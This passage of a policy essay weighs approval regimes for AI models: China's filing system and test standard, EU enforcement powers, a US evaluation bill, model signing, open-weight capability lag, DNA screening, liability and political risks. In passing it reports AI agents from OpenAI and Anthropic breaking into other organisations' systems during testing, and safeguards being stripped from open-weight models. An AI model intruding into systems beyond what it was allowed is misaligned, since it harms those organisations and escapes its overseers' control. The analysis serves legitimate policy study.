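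There is a second, lighter track for some companies that build on somebody else's model. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a consultancy's guide, an app that only calls a filed model needs just local registration, but a company that fine-tunes a model or hosts one itself needs a full filing. This is a workable way to handle altered models. The company that changes a model is responsible for it, and only public services have to file, so regulators don't have to check every altered file.

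The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. The latest totals, for 31 October 2026, are 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions, from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). One company can file several services, so these figures are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out.

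The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, or about two a day. That is fast for a process with official testing, but at that pace, processing the 3 million models on Hugging Face would take more than 3,700 years. China avoids that backlog by requiring approval only when someone offers a service to the public.

### What the Chinese tests look for

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what a company should test before it files. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

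| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; separatism; terrorism; obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health; defamation; breaching privacy |
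| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a service can add filters to catch some of the answers that fail.

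A model can meet an overall pass rate despite a serious weakness. In a run of 2,000 questions, 200 bad answers would still be acceptable, so a model that answered all 50 questions about one risk badly, and the rest well, would score 97.5 per cent. The CAC's own testers might notice the weakness, particularly if the risk was political.

The standard requires 500 questions that a company's model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. Companies also need a filtering library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. They may not collect training data from a source if a sample shows that more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

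None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or escaping human control. Testers could count some of these as terrorism, national security or harm to health, but the standard doesn't require them to measure what a model can do in those areas. Officials have usually tried a filed service, so it is verified in a real sense, but they mostly check what it will say. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from a human rights group, objects that political requirements are becoming part of the design of Chinese AI systems. The filing system shows that a state can run an approval system for more than a thousand services, but it is weak evidence that anyone can approve systems for safety against catastrophe, because China mostly tests for something else.

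The Georgetown centre that translated the standard also doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete. Under the standard, for instance, a company should organise a new safety assessment in-house whenever it makes an important update to a model.

### App stores and clean-up campaigns

In April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against AI products that broke its rules. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists failure to file first among the campaign's targets. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That is almost nine times the 1,586 services and apps that had completed filing or registration by the end of June.

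The campaign also targeted poor filtering, missing labels on AI-generated content and other faults, so many of the 14,000 products may have been caught for reasons unrelated to filing. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that most Chinese AI products are illegal. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* describes all 14,000 as "removed from cyberspace", but the Chinese announcement uses a broader word that means "dealt with". Either way, a large number of products had reached the public before regulators acted, which suggests that they enforce the filing rule partly by catching offenders after release.

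App stores help enforce China's AI rules. During the campaign, Huawei began checking AI filings and content labels when it reviewed apps for its store. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also set strict entry rules for developers and retested samples of apps already in their stores, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), which reports action against another 2,400 websites and apps. Providers that refuse to correct a fault can face a warning, a fine, removal or closure. The four phone makers control both the device and its main app store, so a missing filing number can keep an app away from most of their customers.

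Filing also covers AI that runs on the phone itself. etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) names three such services, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, that the CAC announced in September. In November Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

A provider can't supervise these models from its own servers, so the national standard requires the provider to activate the service through an official channel before first use. The device must keep a keyword filter and a safety log, and the provider must push updates whenever the device is online. Of the rules in force, this one comes closest to a deployment control on a personal machine. But it applies only to the product the provider supplies, and doesn't require the phone to block other models that the owner installs.

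### What filing leaves out

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model without filing, as OpenAI and Anthropic were doing when their agents broke into other organisations' systems. A Chinese company can also sell a service without filing if it sells only abroad.

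If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to block it with "technical measures". Blocking can work against a service on a foreign server, because the user has to connect to it for every answer, but it can't stop a model already copied to the user's machine. The Measures also don't require a private person to get approval before running a model for personal use.

This gap is large because Chinese developers publish so many open-weight models. In July 2026 officials put total downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion, according to a headline in 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry weekly. That figure must include many repeated and automatic downloads. China has the most developed approval system for AI services, but it is also a leading source of weights that anyone can run without approval. The CAC's campaign targeted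 weak safety management of open-source models, among other things, but the published results of its first phase mention only nine open datasets taken down, and no weights.

### The European Commission's new powers

The European Union doesn't require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. The AI Act's duties on developers of such models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

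The Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask to use the model through its ordinary interface or to see its source code. An official panel of scientists can also trigger an inquiry by warning of a systemic risk. Depending on what it finds, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

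Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller developers. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers in the four months since it gained them. It could easily have requested documents without the public knowing, though a fine or a forced withdrawal would be hard to keep secret. Four months is a short time for a contested case, so the lack of a well-known penalty is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

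Under the EU scheme, a model may enter the market unless the Commission finds a reason to stop it, which is the opposite of default refusal. This avoids holding up harmless models, but a dangerous one can be in use before anyone acts. The delay may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can switch it off for every European customer on the same day. If the developer has published the weights, a withdrawal can stop official distribution in Europe, but a recall depends on the people who downloaded them deleting their copies.

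### A bill for federal evaluation in the United States

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Illinois audit law. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, weights and training data on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Illinois law caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

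The tests would look for dangers that China's standard doesn't name, including loss of control and use of the system as a weapon. But the bill would only require developers to take part in the programme before deploying a system, and the system wouldn't have to pass the tests. A developer that took part could release a system despite alarming results. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might lead to stricter rules.

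The bill counts a system as deployed when its developer sells it, releases it or otherwise gives outsiders access. Developers would therefore have to comply before publishing weights, while a refusal could still prevent copying. Running a system inside the company would not count as deployment, so the bill alone would not have stopped the tests behind the Hugging Face attack.

The government has so far preferred voluntary testing. It completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models in early August 2026, and the White House said that Chinese open-weight models would not need American safety tests, according to headlines in the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026) for that week. "Voluntary" may understate the pressure on American companies, since Cato complained that developers had withheld models after government evaluations. The combination is also awkward for anyone worried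 about rogue actors, because the tests apply most readily to models that an American company could switch off, and not to Chinese weights, which nobody can recall.

Two weeks earlier, a Chinese national research center for industrial control system security (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心) had carried a report that the Trump administration intended to limit American companies' use of Chinese open models. In the same week, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, published an open letter asking the government to support the development of open models. A limit on use could influence businesses with lawyers and auditors, but it would be hard to enforce against someone running a model at home. If the Risk Evaluation Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

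### How a publisher signs a model

Laws that approve particular models need a reliable way to show which model a person has. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released tools for this in April 2025, with Google and Nvidia among the contributors. A large model usually consists of several files, so the tools sign a list of them. For a model in four files, the process goes like this:

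1. **Hash.** The publisher's computer calculates a hash for each of the four files.
2. **List.** It puts the four names and hashes into a short document called a manifest.
3. **Identify.** The publisher logs in to an account, such as a company email account, and receives a certificate that links a new signing key to that account for a few minutes.
4. **Sign.** The publisher signs the manifest, discards the private key and records the signature in a public log that nobody can secretly edit.
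5. **Check.** The user's computer hashes the files it has downloaded, compares them with the manifest, and confirms that the signature came from the expected account.

Publishers can also use a long-lived key, but they have to keep it safe for years. With the short-lived key there is almost nothing to steal, although someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign false files. The publisher could discover the fraud by checking the public log.

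A successful signature check proves that the files came from whoever controlled the signing account and that nobody has changed them since. The check still succeeds if someone corrupted the training data before the publisher signed, because the signature covers only the finished files.

Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can sign the altered version under their own name. The signature will be valid, and users can see from it that the original developer didn't make this version. This helps a hospital that wants the original model, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using the altered one.

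Signing would support default refusal only if a testing body added its own signature to the models it approved and machines refused to run the rest. Adding the signature is easy with present tools, but the ordinary inference software people use today will load unsigned files.

### What repositories screen, restrict and remove

Hugging Face automatically scans uploads for malware and accidentally published passwords. Some older model file formats are a particular malware risk because they can contain code that runs when a user opens the file. A newer format, Safetensors, stores only the model's numbers and some labels, so opening the file doesn't run any code. These measures protect people who download a model, but they aren't designed to stop those people from using it to harm others.

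Repositories can also restrict access. On Hugging Face, the publisher of a "gated" model can require users to log in, share their contact details, accept a licence and wait for approval. Meta has distributed its Llama models this way. Gating records who asked for the weights and deters casual users, but the publisher loses control of the weights once an approved user downloads them.

The repository's strongest measure is to remove a model. In June 2022, after AI researchers protested, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for racist abuse. By then people had already downloaded it. Hugging Face intervenes based on its judgement of a particular model. A lack of safeguards is evidently not enough by itself to make it intervene, because ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on the site that their publishers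 advertised as having none.

A stricter repository could require test results before accepting an upload. That would make dangerous models harder to find but also put much of the site out of reach of students and hobbyists. Publishers could move to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, or share the files directly. The main benefit would be to slow the spread of a new model in its first days, before many copies exist.

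Nvidia will soon make these decisions if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions came alongside a longer investigation into Nvidia's conduct and may not lead to a lawsuit. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* breaks the price down into about $11.9 billion for Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion to retain its staff. The purchase had not closed by early December.

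### Removing the DeepSeek app in South Korea

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and its chatbot app became one of the most popular in the world. Privacy regulators in several countries objected to how the app handled personal data. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while the company changed its practices to comply with Korean law. DeepSeek agreed, and from 15 February people in South Korea could no longer download the app from Apple's or Google's store.

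| Way of using DeepSeek | After 15 February 2025 | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| New downloads from the Korean app stores | Stopped | The suspension did |
| Apps already on people's phones | Kept working | DeepSeek refusing Korean users, or a network block |
| DeepSeek's website | Kept working | The same |
| R1 on other companies' cloud services | Kept working | Each provider withdrawing the model |
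| Downloads of R1's weights | Continued | Every site that hosted them taking them down |
| Copies of the weights on people's machines | Kept working | A check in each machine |

The suspension lasted about ten weeks. The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its practices and the app returned to the stores on 28 April. The suspension was a reasonable success as a privacy measure, because the regulator got DeepSeek to change its conduct by cutting off new customers.

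Removing the app would have been a poor way to stop anyone from using R1. The app connected users to the model on DeepSeek's servers, so removing it affected only one route to a service that DeepSeek still controlled. Once DeepSeek published the weights, people could also run R1 on other hardware. The model has 671 billion weights, which fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so running it takes at least nine GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek had also released much smaller, weaker models trained on R1's answers, including one with 8 billion weights that fits on a good gaming graphics card.

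Users who ran the weights on their own computers avoided the problem that worried the commission, because their prompts never went to DeepSeek. A privacy regulator therefore has good reason to object to the app but little reason to object to the weights file. For someone worried about a dangerous capability, the file matters more than the app.

Three days after the suspension began, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. China's approval tests focus on political content, and DeepSeek had to pass them to offer its chatbot there. Working outside China with the published weights, Perplexity was able to remove those restrictions within a month of R1's release. Developers could remove safety restrictions from a published model in the same way, whichever government had approved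 them.

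## Systems beyond the controls, and other defences

South Korea could remove DeepSeek's app but not the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded. Default refusal is meant to cover enough dangerous systems to make a difference, so its value depends on how many would remain outside it and how quickly that number grows.

### Old chips, home computers and foreign factories

A check built into new chips doesn't affect chips that people already own. Petrie and colleagues suggest fitting installed chips with seals and cameras that would reveal tampering, and checking whether a firmware update could turn processors already in the hardware into guarantee processors. Either would suit a data centre that wants to pass an inspection, but an owner who doesn't want to cooperate can keep using the old chips until they wear out. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 35 per cent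 would still work after ten years.

Personal computers are a larger gap, because designers of chip controls mostly leave them out on purpose. Petrie and colleagues imagine a future in which rogue actors occasionally stockpile gaming cards or unrestricted AI chips, but intelligence agencies, helped by AI, find them before they can do real harm. Agencies could plausibly find a warehouse full of chips, but it is optimistic to expect them to find one person with a gaming computer, who looks like millions of other customers.

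Some chips will also come from factories outside the scheme. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by making unrestricted ones again. Controls in chips also depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced ones, and Ansari expects that concentration to last only about as long as it would take to develop and install the controls.

Training is difficult to spread over many small machines because they must communicate constantly, but inference is much easier to spread. A thousand home computers can each run their own copy of a small model without exchanging data. Several computers can also share one large model, though slowly. If ten computers each hold a tenth of the model and each transfer between them takes 50 milliseconds, each token takes at least half a second and a 500-token answer takes more than four minutes. Limits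 on fast links between chips would barely affect either arrangement.

Petrie and colleagues accept most of this. They write that flexHEG will probably govern only "the most compute-intensive frontier of AI development", so intelligence agencies would still have to look for terrorists in the usual ways. They make an exception for controlled deployment, which they say could keep even widely used models under control if developers trained them on flexHEG devices that never let the weights leave.

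### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one capability score. It measured each day's lag by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Under a stricter rule that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

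The true lag may be longer. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But it also notes that testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

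For deployment controls, dangerous abilities matter more than average ones. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

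The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But open models are cheap to use. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. Safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests of the open models.

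In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. That is close to AISI's range of four to seven months, so the gap may have stopped narrowing. AISI also measured an unusually large jump in hacking ability with two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If AISI's range applied to them, open equivalents would have arrived between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

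### Running last year's frontier at home

The best open-weight models still need several data-centre chips. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a model running on a single gaming card, costing under $2,500, could match the best performance of any model from 6 to 12 months earlier. One example in its data is EXAONE 4.0, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights from the South Korean company LG. It scored 74 per cent on a test of graduate-level science in July 2025, close to the 75 per cent scored by OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of December 2024.

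EXAONE fits on a gaming card because its weights can be stored at lower precision. At half a byte each, its 32 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, and the card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch cautions that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than its estimate.

Laptops can run increasingly capable models too. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the score of the best model a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on a widely used index of AI ability in the two years to May 2026. It describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months. The improvement is large, but the doubling rate is not very meaningful because a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20.

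The price of inference is falling as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. Prices reflect competition and better chips as well as more efficient models, so they exaggerate how quickly the number of chips needed is falling, but they do show what an attacker would pay. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 next year and $10 to $40 the year after.

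### From a thousand chips to one

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls every year, separately from the price of running it. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold fall each year. Epoch AI has since estimated a sixfold annual fall. Developers who are catching up may reduce it even faster, because they can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's answers. A much faster rate, such as sixteenfold a year, is therefore worth including.

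Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 1,000 chips today. If the requirement falls by a factor of f each year, training will take 1,000 / f^t chips after t years. The requirement reaches one chip when f^t = 1,000, so t = log 1,000 / log f. The last column of the table starts instead from 100,000 chips, about the scale of the largest training runs. It shows the requirement after 5.5 years, the shortest time in the estimate Ansari cites for developing on-chip controls and making them widespread.

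| Yearly fall in computing for training | Time for 1,000 chips to become one | Chips needed in 5.5 years for a run that takes 100,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6.3 years | about 240 |
| Sixfold | 3.9 years | about 5 |
| Sixteenfold | 2.5 years | less than one |

These figures assume that chips don't improve and that the training run takes the same time. Faster chips would let small groups reach a given capability sooner. But the trend could slow down, and some abilities may need a minimum amount of computing. Even so, at a sixfold fall, controls that we start developing now would arrive too late to stop a small group from training something as capable as today's best models. They could still apply to the much larger models that companies will be training by then.

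Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want limits on training, acknowledge that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit outdated. They propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing than before. This would keep the limit effective but steadily extend it to smaller training runs. If the computing needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 1.3 × 10^21 within five years to cover models of the same ability. One H100 running at 40 per cent efficiency can do that many operations in about 37 days, so the limit would by then apply to anyone with a single data-centre chip.

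A control on computing power therefore works only for a limited time. By the same formula, extending a control to groups with a tenth as many chips adds about 2.1 years if the computing power needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, 1.3 years if it falls sixfold and ten months if it falls sixteenfold. That extra time also depends on everyone who has trained such a model keeping the weights secret, because once someone publishes them, nobody else needs to train one. Recent experience suggests that a comparable open-weight model follows a closed one within months.

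The extra time would be quite valuable if people used it to build defences that work whichever AI system an attacker has, but of little use if everyone only waited.

### Screening DNA orders

In Tegmark and Omohundro's bioterrorism example, the DNA synthesiser could stop the plot even if every check on AI failed. Companies that make DNA to order already use a simpler safeguard, comparing each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If a sequence matches, they ask who the customer is and why they want it, and they can refuse the order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group founded in 2009, do this voluntarily and say they represent about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity.

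The best evidence that screening can keep up with AI comes from a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025). They used AI to design altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, without making any of them. Existing screening software missed many of the designs, but an updated version caught on average 97 per cent of those most likely to work. The researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it, and the software's makers could fix it with an update, which is far quicker than replacing a generation of AI chips.

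DNA suppliers have screened orders less well than the technology allows. In a test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), 36 of 38 providers supplied pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus that careful screening should have caught. The pieces were harmless on their own, and the FBI had approved the test. Screening in the United States was mostly voluntary. A 2024 federal framework would have required researchers with government funding to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

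Screening doesn't cover laboratories that make their own DNA, unless their synthesisers have a similar check built in. It also does nothing about hacking or other dangers that don't involve DNA. But compulsory screening seems to offer a lot of protection for little disruption against the danger that supporters of default refusal mention most. It would affect a few hundred companies at most, and honest customers would hardly notice it.

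### Early access for defenders

If closed models lead open ones by several months, people who defend computer systems can use the closed models first. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

AI is already useful for finding and repairing software flaws. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest for systems that do this without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. This is good evidence that AI can do the technical work cheaply, though the contest didn't test how quickly the owners of real systems would install the repairs.

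Software fixes are often slow to install. A large software company can release an update within days, but a hospital may have old equipment that it can't restart, or no staff to test the update. A few months' notice is valuable to the company but may be too short for the hospital. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should get basic security right and also use AI in their defence.

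Defenders sometimes use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also mentions Antares, Cisco's set of open-weight models for finding flaws in code. A rule that blocked unapproved models could therefore delay defenders too, particularly in an emergency, when there is no time to apply for approval. Any list of approved models would need to include some that are good at cyber defence.

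### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can't monitor how people use open-weight models, but they can choose what the models learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed texts about biology that could be misused. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing used in training. The models knew much less about the dangerous topics than models trained on unfiltered data, and did about as well on everything else.

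The filtered models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. This may be the most promising result for open-weight models, because the safeguard is a lack of knowledge, which users cannot switch off.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The experiments tested what small models knew about biology, not whether they could help someone make a weapon, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, since programmers need to understand security flaws to avoid them. It also can't change models that developers have already published. AISI judges that no safeguard for open-weight models guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

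### Liability

A developer that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to filter the training data or reconsider publishing the weights. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product. People who suffer injury or property damage from defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, so it will not cover much of what hobbyists publish.

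Evidence from other industries suggests that companies respond to liability. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers with moderate liability costs did more research on their products, while very high costs had the opposite effect. This may not carry over to AI, where a victim may struggle to show which model an attacker used, let alone that the model was defective.

Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it. Neither liability nor insurance deters a rogue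 actor whom no court can reach.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for building up such defences instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They call attempts to limit access "non-proliferation", after the treaties on nuclear weapons, and use the term to cover export controls, licensing and restrictions on open-weight models. They argue that because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, restrictions must become steadily more intrusive to have the same effect. The figures on computing power strongly support this part of their case.

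Their deeper objection is that non-proliferation is brittle. It works only if nearly everyone complies, and a society that relies on it may be unprepared when someone doesn't. It also leaves a few companies in control of AI, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone at once. Resilience spreads the work among many organisations, and the failure of one defence need not be a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails. A model asked to write a polite message from a bank has no way to check whether the person asking works for the bank. Email filters and web browsers can use better information, and they work equally well against messages written by people. The measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders adopt AI, would be useful even if the worst fears about AI turned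 out to be wrong.

Their argument depends partly on the prediction that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. People who expect a sudden jump in dangerous abilities will have less confidence in that adaptation. The argument is also weaker against temporary controls than against permanent ones, since resilience takes time to build and temporary controls might provide some of that time. Controls conflict with building resilience mainly when they use up money and political goodwill, or keep useful models from defenders.

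The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some attacks move faster than any defence. Epoch reported an example in October 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for security fixes before users receive the update, so attackers can use the fixes to find flaws that users are still exposed to. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 study the published fixes for six releases. For each release, it produced a working attack that needed a single click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000.

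Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. In the same article, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Both can be right, because a good defence spreads but may reach some organisations only after they have been attacked.

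With software, defenders can at least shorten the delay. Mozilla could publish its fixes and the update closer together, and AI could help test updates faster. Shortening the delay is harder with a new disease. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials won approval in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, hopes to cut that to 100 days. If infections doubled every week and nothing slowed them, they would multiply about 20,000-fold in 100 days, before anyone had manufactured or delivered the vaccine in quantity.

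The case for delaying access is therefore strongest for biological weapons, where repairs come too late, and weakest for crimes such as phishing, where defences adapt quickly and offenders already have adequate tools. But chip controls delay access to whole models, so a government that wanted a few more years of protection from engineered viruses would also have to hold back models that people use for everything else. DNA screening protects against engineered viruses without delaying access to those models.

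## Who would hold the power to refuse

Whoever decides which AI systems go on an approved list can keep off a dangerous model, but can also keep off one that belongs to a political opponent, a competitor or a foreign government. How much default refusal would limit freedom therefore depends on who decides, who can overrule them, and whether the people they refuse have an alternative.

### Opponents, rivals and harmless work

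A government could refuse to approve systems its opponents rely on, or make approval depend on what a system outputs, as China's filing system already does. This can happen through app stores without any new law. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration officers. EFF, an American digital rights group, attributes the removal at least partly to threats from the US government, and notes that Google quickly followed of its own accord. EFF expects authorities to use any such approval system against things they don't like.

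Refusing to renew a licence could stop every machine an organisation owns with almost no effort, whereas seizing computers takes officers and a warrant for each building. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a warning by the researcher Jai Vipra that governments could use effective chip controls to shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including ordinary business that competed with a favoured company. Supporters of controls can reply that governments already seize computers and block websites, and that a safety law could forbid refusals on political grounds and let courts reverse them, which is a good answer in countries with independent courts.

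Established companies could also shape the list to their rivals' disadvantage, even unintentionally. A $500,000 evaluation would take 0.05 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $1 billion, but half if it were $1 million. Nvidia would have unusual influence over a list that covered both its chips and Hugging Face, the model repository it has agreed to buy. A public body could set the tests, publish them and subsidise small developers. Gomes also wants open standards for attestation, so that any chipmaker can comply. These measures would address the fees and the secrecy, but the largest developers would probably still supply much of the expertise for writing the tests.

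The most common harm would be delays to harmless work that nobody had examined yet. A regulator could reduce these delays by letting low-risk systems start at once and giving itself, say, 30 days to object. Most users would then hardly notice the scheme. However, a dangerous system misclassified as low-risk could also run for 30 days before the regulator objected, which is long enough for someone to copy it or use it in an attack.

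### China's questions to Nvidia

In July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

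Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in remote off-switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He contrasted such a switch with optional tools that the owner controls, such as software for finding or wiping a lost phone.

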